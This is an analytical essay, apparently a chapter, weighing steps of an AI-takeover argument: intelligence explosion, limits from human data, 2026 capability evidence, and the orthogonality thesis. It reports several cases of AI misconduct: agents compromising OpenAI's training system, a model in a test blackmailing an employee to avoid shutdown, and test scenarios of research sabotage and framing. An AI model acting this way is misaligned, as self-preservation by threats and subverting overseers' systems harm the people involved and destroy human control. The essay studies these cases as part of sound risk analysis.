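In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, including bottlenecks like this one. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rapid growth also often levels off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite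 by 2026.

Thorstad argues that improvement runs into physical limits on energy, materials and the size of components. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. This is a good reason to expect chips to improve more slowly, but people could still build more of them or write better software.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in ratings. The evidence from ratings is weaker than it looks, because ratings, like bits of optimisation, are logarithmic measures. If we ignore draws, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise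 in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

Animal brains also show that adding neurons can have enormous effects even with diminishing returns. Gwern points out that a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not obviously eleven times as clever. A human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each additional neuron may have contributed less than the one before, but humans have changed the planet far more than cats have.

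The problem of ideas becoming harder to find has a more formal reply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard model in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling *A* then doubles the amount of research labour, and

rate of change of *A* = *k* · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *k* is a constant, λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and β is higher when ideas become harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and growth accelerates, even though each improvement takes more work than the last. If β is 1.3 instead, the exponent is 0.5 and *A* grows with the square of time. *A* still eventually passes any given level, so diminishing returns in this model slow progress but don't set a ceiling on it.

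Ord doubts the most extreme forecasts, in which *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. For that to happen, the time needed to produce each new generation of AI would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, and he expects any real process to stop short of that. But he adds that *A* might grow by many orders of magnitude before levelling off.

Which exponent is realistic is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort, where a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with considerable uncertainty. They also assume that nothing else becomes a bottleneck, but computing power might, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if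 additional thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, better software alone could cause an explosion only under conditions in which human researchers could cause one without AI's help. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity ultimately depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do.

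*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a short period of self-improvement large enough to affect safety is credible. Thorstad's arguments concern how fast a singularity could happen, and he does not say that one is physically impossible. Step 2 requires only that machines can eventually get far beyond people. His arguments therefore matter more for step 5, because slow growth would give rivals and governments time to respond.

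### The ceiling of human data

A model that learns by imitating human writing may not be limited to the level of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist can report an experiment by looking at the result and writing it down, but a model has to work out the chemistry to predict the report. A model can also combine the knowledge of thousands of specialists. Still, human writing contains few examples of plans that no human could make. Chan and colleagues warn that humans may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems, and that after 2028 the supply of internet data may grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

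Reinforcement learning overcomes the shortage of demonstrations. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The improved model then tries harder problems. The program AlphaZero surpassed human players at Go this way, by playing against itself without studying any human games. With this method, progress depends on how good the checker is, and checking a proof is often much easier than finding one.

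The method needs some initial success to build on. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have about ten successes to learn from after 10,000 attempts, but one that succeeds once in a trillion will almost certainly have none. The method also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. AI researchers can often test a change to a program quickly, whereas biologists may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. If the only test of a political strategy is whether human judges like it, training will favour strategies that appeal to the judges, whether or not those strategies would work. The human-data ceiling is therefore a weak objection in mathematics and programming, but a stronger one in fields where nobody can easily check the answer.

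### Near and distant ceilings

Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for a task to leave little room above human ability. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like forecasting the weather a month ahead. Go turned out to be neither. People had studied it for centuries, yet programs now play far better than any human, so long human effort is weak evidence that a ceiling is near. According to Gwern, by 2018 a human partner no longer added anything to a program's play. Programs reached this level even though analysing Go positions is, in complexity theory, possibly harder than NP.

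In some kinds of engineering, as in noughts and crosses, people can already get close to the best possible result. A superintelligence could hardly improve on a program that comes within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest route, or on large electrical transformers, which waste only about one per cent of the energy that passes through them. But most engineering seems to have far more room for improvement. Living cells build copies of themselves from simple materials, which no engineer's machine can match, so designs much better than ours must be possible.

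Science, like Go and unlike noughts and crosses, probably leaves a lot of room for performance above the human level, at least where progress depends on finding a good theory or proof among a vast number of candidates. Where progress depends on experiments, there may be just as much room, but reaching the limit takes longer.

It is harder to say whether persuasion has a limit near the human level. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it difficult to control one person precisely for a long time. But a persuader gets feedback from every reply in a conversation, and one who needs any ten supporters out of a million people doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do. An AI may therefore be able to far exceed human skill at finding people who are ready to agree, even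 if it can't get much better than humans at changing firm convictions.

A low limit on performance in a narrow task also need not limit performance in a broader one. According to Arbital, a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent. More benign workarounds are common. For example, a farmer who cannot predict next month's rain can still dig a reservoir.

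## What present AI systems show about optimisation power

Step 2 of the argument requires superhuman results on nearly all the tasks that matter. By December 2026, AI systems had achieved such results in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. In some other work they were still less reliable than a skilled person, though often much faster.

### Tasks with a reliable check

The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next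 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The conjecture had been open for 167 years, so this was a superhuman result in any ordinary sense. Its score in bits depends on the default distribution. If mathematicians working without AI had one chance in a thousand of finding a proof in the same period, the score is about 10 bits. If the default is typing Lean symbols at random, the score could be millions of bits.

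Valid proofs are extremely rare among possible texts, so finding one takes strong optimisation. This proof also gives some evidence of conceptual understanding. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that the proof covers a whole family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. A method that general probably relies on more than blind search. However, the proof was much longer than necessary. A version that appeared on 25 November needed only 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

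Famous successes can give too favourable a picture, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. Results that haven't been checked by computer also need more caution. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others.

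ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar situations. Its small interactive environments come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

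A player of ARC-AGI-3 needs understanding to infer how an environment works, and optimisation to reach the goal once it is clear. Since people can solve all the environments, even a perfect score is evidence only of roughly human ability on this kind of task. But the models closed nearly the whole gap in eight months.

### Research and engineering

Most work has no clear end point. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. In October the agents finished, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changed during the year, so part of the rise may reflect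 better choices of task.

The averages combine very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about 20 per cent of the time if the chances were independent.

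Tasks like these require both understanding and optimisation, because an agent must work out what is wrong with a program and keep acting until the program works. The success rates are not superhuman, since OpenAI describes each task by how long it would take a person. The agents partly make up for this with the amount of work they do. In October they put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and a team that can easily check the results can discard the failures.

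Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

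The estimate surprised informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use, since adding recent internal ones raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

This does not mean that Claude's optimisation power grew 1.9 times as fast. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but gaining ten points at the bottom of a scale may take much more or much less ability than gaining ten at the top. Models can also reach the top of a scale, where it no longer measures improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities of public models were becoming harder to measure as the models improved.

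METR's measurement is closer to Bostrom's sense of optimisation power, the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from training models on more computing power, so if better software alone doubled the overall pace, software must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, and AI must have multiplied labour by four to nine. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on a very uncertain factor of about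 ten. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computing power for their experiments. The objection uses a similar model, which Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

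Tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if the stock of computers is fixed, but 4.2 times if computing power for experiments doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this growth in computing power is included. The dispute over AI's share matters for forecasts of self-improvement, because building more chips and power stations takes longer than copying a program.

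### Weaker results and uneven profiles

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' research judgement by having them choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would match the best model's score about once in 25 tries, and the best of several random guessers would match it more often. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance (Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

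The model that achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 showed no sign of being able to tell good research proposals from bad ones. A likely reason is that proposals can't be checked quickly, since testing one may take months. The experts' labels of which proposals are good are also opinions, so some of the models' answers that were counted as errors may be correct.

Physical control is another weak area. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is steering, since a robot has to correct its movements as it goes, but it is not reliable enough for most jobs. The result also shows that a model's knowledge of objects and movement carries over only partly to controlling a body.

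Researchers call such profiles "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile instead of relying on a single score. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an older example, an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The AI invented the address of its own payment account, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

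Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect AI systems to be strange intelligences, which combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern unlike the human one, sometimes within a single field. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Measuring that ability on one scale requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and equally sensible decisions give very different rankings. Humans have gaps too. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

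A single silly mistake or brilliant result therefore doesn't show whether a system has great general ability. The Riemann proof alone can't establish step 2, and a failure at shopkeeping can't refute it. But strangeness makes it hard to say when a machine has become a superintelligence, because the standard definition requires it to be far ahead of humans in virtually every field.

But if all of a system's abilities keep improving, even the weakest may eventually pass the human level, by which time the strongest will be far above it. The system may also become dangerous before then, if it does not need its weakest abilities to outwit people.

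### Do capable models become more coherent?

A powerful optimiser has to keep pushing in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

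Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct answer, and variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. A student who always picks the same wrong answer has high bias and no variance. The researchers defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

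The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety.

In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

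The effect of model size on coherence depended on how difficult the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every kind. On easy questions, their variance fell faster than their bias, so they became more coherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

A simpler experiment isolated the same effect. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, one step at a time. In larger networks bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI systems, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by incoherence.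 Those ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as more incoherent, but the survey measured people's impressions rather than actual behaviour.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure gives weaker support for this than it may seem to. In the coding tests, they scored an attempt 1 for each automatic check it passed and 0 for each it failed. If a model passes a check with probability *p*, then

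error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

and variance divided by error is simply *p*. On a single check, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1, although the first is much better at the task. Over many checks, a high score means that the model mostly fails checks it often passes.

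Such failures are the easiest to remove. Suppose one program solves each problem in a set on half its attempts, while another always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest. The first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. With ten attempts at each problem and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the first solves 99.9 per cent of the problems and the second still solves only half.

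When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If variance starts as half of the error, averaging 32 answers cuts it to about 3 per cent of the remaining error. They point out that averaging rarely works for actions in the world, because an agent that has deleted a file or signed a contract usually can't try again.

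Without correction, small slips should add up over a long task. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of this. If agents went wrong at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a success rate of 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply 21 per cent on tasks twice as long. The observed rate was 35 per cent. In March, the predicted rate was 5 per cent and the observed rate was 13 per cent. Perhaps the agents notice and repair many of their slips. But tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, and researchers may hand over only the long tasks they expect to go well, so the comparison can't confirm this.

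Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system could behave over time optimise one fixed goal, so a system is unlikely to become an optimiser without considerable effort. Yet behaviours that produce good chess or correct Lean proofs are also vanishingly rare, and training finds them because developers reward the results. Developers have the same reason to reward agents for pursuing a goal consistently.

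The study is also limited because all its models date from 2025, before the results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, and because its tasks had well-defined right answers. The researchers worry that if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen objective, most of its errors could come from consistently pursuing that objective.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that larger models are *more* coherent. It asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, and their choices contained fewer of the cycles that a money pump exploits.

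One objection is that the answers may depend on how the researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can change greatly with the format of the question. A utility function that fits the answers to one questionnaire may therefore not predict the answers to another, let alone what the model does as an agent.

The two findings are still compatible. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers to each question, which averages out variation, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured the variation itself. A model could have fairly consistent preferences on average and still make unpredictable mistakes on long tasks, as people do. For step 2, these mistakes matter most where nobody can check the work or undo them.

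### Where the optimiser is

An optimiser may be a model, a model with its tools and search procedures, or a whole company of people and machines. The definition of optimisation power suggests measuring each part's contribution by removing the part and seeing how much less likely the result becomes. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 drops from 100 to 70.3 per cent without the adapted setup. The surrounding software therefore supplied some of the optimisation, although no setup would have made up for a much weaker model.

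When two agents produce a result together, their individual contributions need not add up to the total. Suppose two people open a safe with a six-digit code. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so opening the safe counts as about 20 bits of optimisation. If both people know the whole code, removing either one loses nothing. If the code is the sum of two secret numbers and each person knows one of them, removing either person loses all 20 bits. The question of what share of the Riemann proof belongs to Claude may have no exact answer for the same reason. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without that guidance.

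People still did most of the high-level steering in AI research in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research into phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what the AI agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. They also set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. But their control was incomplete. In July, OpenAI had to temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised it.

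AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research and development. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

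## Whether understanding human values would make an AI friendly

A superintelligence would probably understand human values well, because otherwise it would struggle to predict or outwit people. Step 3 of the argument is that this understanding would not by itself determine what the machine optimised for. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a machine's goals as independent of its abilities, but a real machine that learned what people value might come to value it too.

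### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Exceptions include goals too complicated for a very simple system to represent, and the final goal of being stupid, since a machine with that goal would not stay intelligent for long.

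This is only a claim about what is possible. A concert pianist could hate music, but we can't infer from that how many do.

One argument for the thesis uses the kind of loop that would turn Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI into an agent. In this loop, a program repeatedly queries a predictor for the action that would produce the most *G*, then carries out that action. Changing *G* from cured patients to paperclips does not change the predictor's understanding. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to hold that no machine could answer such queries about bad goals, or that nobody could connect the answers to actions.

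People sometimes use "orthogonality" for stronger claims. One is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent:

P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees friendliness, but it gives no reason to expect an unfriendly machine. The most capable systems will almost certainly not have a random sample of possible goals, because developers abandon or retrain systems whose goals make them useless. The training methods developers use may still be likely to produce capable systems with unfriendly goals, but that claim needs evidence about those methods.

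### The genie that knows but doesn't care

A common objection to stories like the Golem Genie is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers meant. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore put this as a dilemma. Suppose a machine told to maximise human pleasure plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip. If it can't tell that people didn't mean this, it must be confused about so much else that it could never have become powerful. If it can tell, Loosemore saw no reason for it to go ahead.

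Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar point in a review of Bostrom's book. According to MIRI's reply to the review, Davis argued that an AI could not manipulate people well without understanding what they consider moral, because they would distrust one that seemed amoral. Once it understood this, he found it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting it to behave morally. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* gives a version based on machine learning. Developers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can write down exactly how to do either, so Garfinkel asks why human preferences should be different.

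Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote the reply to Davis, summed up his answer to Loosemore as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Loosemore's dilemma leaves out the possibility of a machine that understands exactly what its makers meant but has no goal of doing it. People can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. In an example from a MIRI research agenda, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraception is abhorrent.

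Bensinger argued that we cannot easily fix this by telling the machine to do what we mean, because somebody has to build a goal into the first version before it is clever enough to understand that instruction. That version's goal then shapes every later one, so by the time the machine understands what its makers intended, it may already be pursuing something else. The makers also cannot simply ask a superintelligence what goal they should have given it, because they would have to trust the answer.

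Davis suggested having the machine do what an admirable dead person, such as Gandhi, would have wanted. One advantage is that the machine could not change Gandhi's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but the programmers would still have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. Bensinger added that progress in ethics is harder to check than progress in computer vision. People disagree about the right answers, and a moral failure need not make a machine less powerful, so its makers may not notice that anything needs fixing.

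Bensinger is right to distinguish knowing a value from being moved by it, because a system's model of the world can include a value that its actions don't promote. His point about timing depends more on how people build the machine. A language model now learns a great deal about human values from predicting human writing, before developers do most of the work of shaping its goals.

### Barnett's argument from language models

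Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should think the problem easier than they once did. He accepted that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 cared about them. His argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the task of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is. Understanding alone is not enough for this, since an AI that understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly, and Barnett expected its successors soon to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could then use their judgments as the function.

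Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In 2010, someone wrote on a forum that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early.

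Barnett summarises MIRI's reply, in what he admits is a rough caricature, as saying that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. Soares has written that the problem is mostly how to point powerful cognition "at anything at all", and less what to point it at. The earlier writings Barnett quotes suggest that MIRI expected trouble with both.

A different reply is that ordinary human judgement may be too low a standard. A function could agree with people about familiar outcomes and still give a high score to a bizarre one that nobody had considered. Barnett thinks the human standard is fair, because Yudkowsky, in his essay about the Outcome Pump, asked only for the judgements already in the user's brain.

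Barnett's argument does not refute step 3, and he would probably agree. But it makes step 3 less alarming in practice, because if a model can judge behaviour by human standards, developers can use those judgements to train it or another model.

### Whether understanding could change a machine's goals

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and some of them reject step 3 because they expect a superintelligence to discover these truths and act on them. This would make the machine friendly only if it could find the truths by reasoning, believing them moved it to act, and the truths favoured humans. Each condition is open to doubt. For example, a person can believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it, and under a morality that counted all pleasure equally, it might be right to replace us with happier machines.

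*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, defends a strong form of the convergence view. According to the essay, intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse, so a machine that keeps improving itself can't keep a goal that conflicts with objective value. The essay's examples of objective value include spheres, which enclose the most volume for their surface area, and the hexagons of a honeycomb.

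The examples show only that some means are more efficient than others. Hexagonal cells need about 7 per cent less wall than square ones of the same area, whatever they hold. The essay also proposes that complexity is valuable in itself, and that a superintelligence would therefore preserve humans and the biosphere. Even if complexity is valuable in itself, the machine might be able to replace us with something more complex.

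The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) make a more careful objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*. They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a machine will escape human control, they mean general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. When they say any goal can go with any level of intelligence, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might give up a foolish goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to outwit us.

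Their objection works against anyone who moves between the two senses without noticing. But a machine that can reconsider its goal may still keep it, and a machine with enough instrumental skill in enough fields could outwit people without ever asking whether its goal was worthwhile. The disagreement is then about whether a machine could acquire such broad skill without learning to judge its own goals. Planning requires evaluating and revising subgoals, so a general planner may have most of what it needs to reconsider its final goal, though it would still need some standard to judge that goal by.

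Jilk offers a reason why a machine would be forced to find one. Each machine in an intelligence explosion has reason to preserve its purposes through the next improvement. But Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property, or none do). A machine could prove that one particular change was safe, but it would then have to rely on the program that checked the proof, and on whatever had checked that program. So it can't improve itself and also be certain of keeping its purposes.

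The machine must therefore decide how much change to risk and which parts of its purposes matter most. Jilk argues that its purposes can't guide this decision, because any such guidance would already be part of them. The machine would have to think beyond them, using concepts much like ours. It might then decide to oppose some of its basic drives, as people sometimes do.

This last step does not follow for a machine with a utility function. Suppose a machine that values only paperclips could make a thousand by itself. It could instead build a successor with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the goal and making a million paperclips, and a 10 per cent chance of making none. The successor would make 900,000 on average, so the machine should build it, and it can decide this without considering whether paperclips are worth making. It can also use its existing goal to evaluate a partial change, such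 as a successor that values both paperclips and staples, by how many paperclips that successor would make.

Jilk's argument is stronger for a machine whose purposes are vague or conflicting. A system that learned its purposes from human language might have such purposes, since it would have to interpret words such as "fair" or "helpful" before it could preserve what they stand for.

### Where questioning would lead

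A machine that questioned its goals could only judge one preference by others it had, and those would not necessarily match human standards. A person who reconsiders a career likewise judges it by other things they care about, such as their family or health. Jilk accepts that his conclusions do not guarantee a good outcome for humans. He expects a machine to ask largely about itself, such as whether a successor would destroy it.

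Reflection could even weaken a machine's respect for human values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them. For example, parents may believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers' children only because ancestors with that belief left more descendants. A machine could doubt its own goals on similar grounds, because they came from a training process that rewarded high scores, but it would have just as much reason to doubt human values.

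Training on human writing may at least start a machine off with values close to ours. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), originally a document for Anthropic staff, compares the values that the model Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each reach after ideal reflection. evhub thought the choice between them was close and leaned towards Claude, but remained very worried about future systems. Nobody can test this comparison yet, because nobody knows how to carry out ideal reflection.

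In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training (training in how to behave). Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This does not rule out far more intelligent systems converging on the same values.

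### What training changes in current models

Current models sometimes recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's models into fictional situations where an AI could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, a model learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. A model that chose to threaten him wrote that this "could be considered blackmail", but that a shutdown would permanently end its ability to serve its goal. What a model writes may not reveal everything that caused its action, but this passage is hard to explain as a failure to understand what blackmail is.

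The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
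| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training an AI to imitate the right action helped only a little, while teaching it the reasons for that action helped a great deal. Training on advice worked as well as the largest set of examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the AI in the advice never faced temptation itself. It also made the AI behave better on a broader set of automated tests.

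Claude wrote the advice by drafting answers and then revising them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the final revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. This supports the practical side of Barnett's argument, because the developers used a model's understanding of values to change how a model behaved. The understanding alone had not been enough, since Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the advice, misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests before the extra training.

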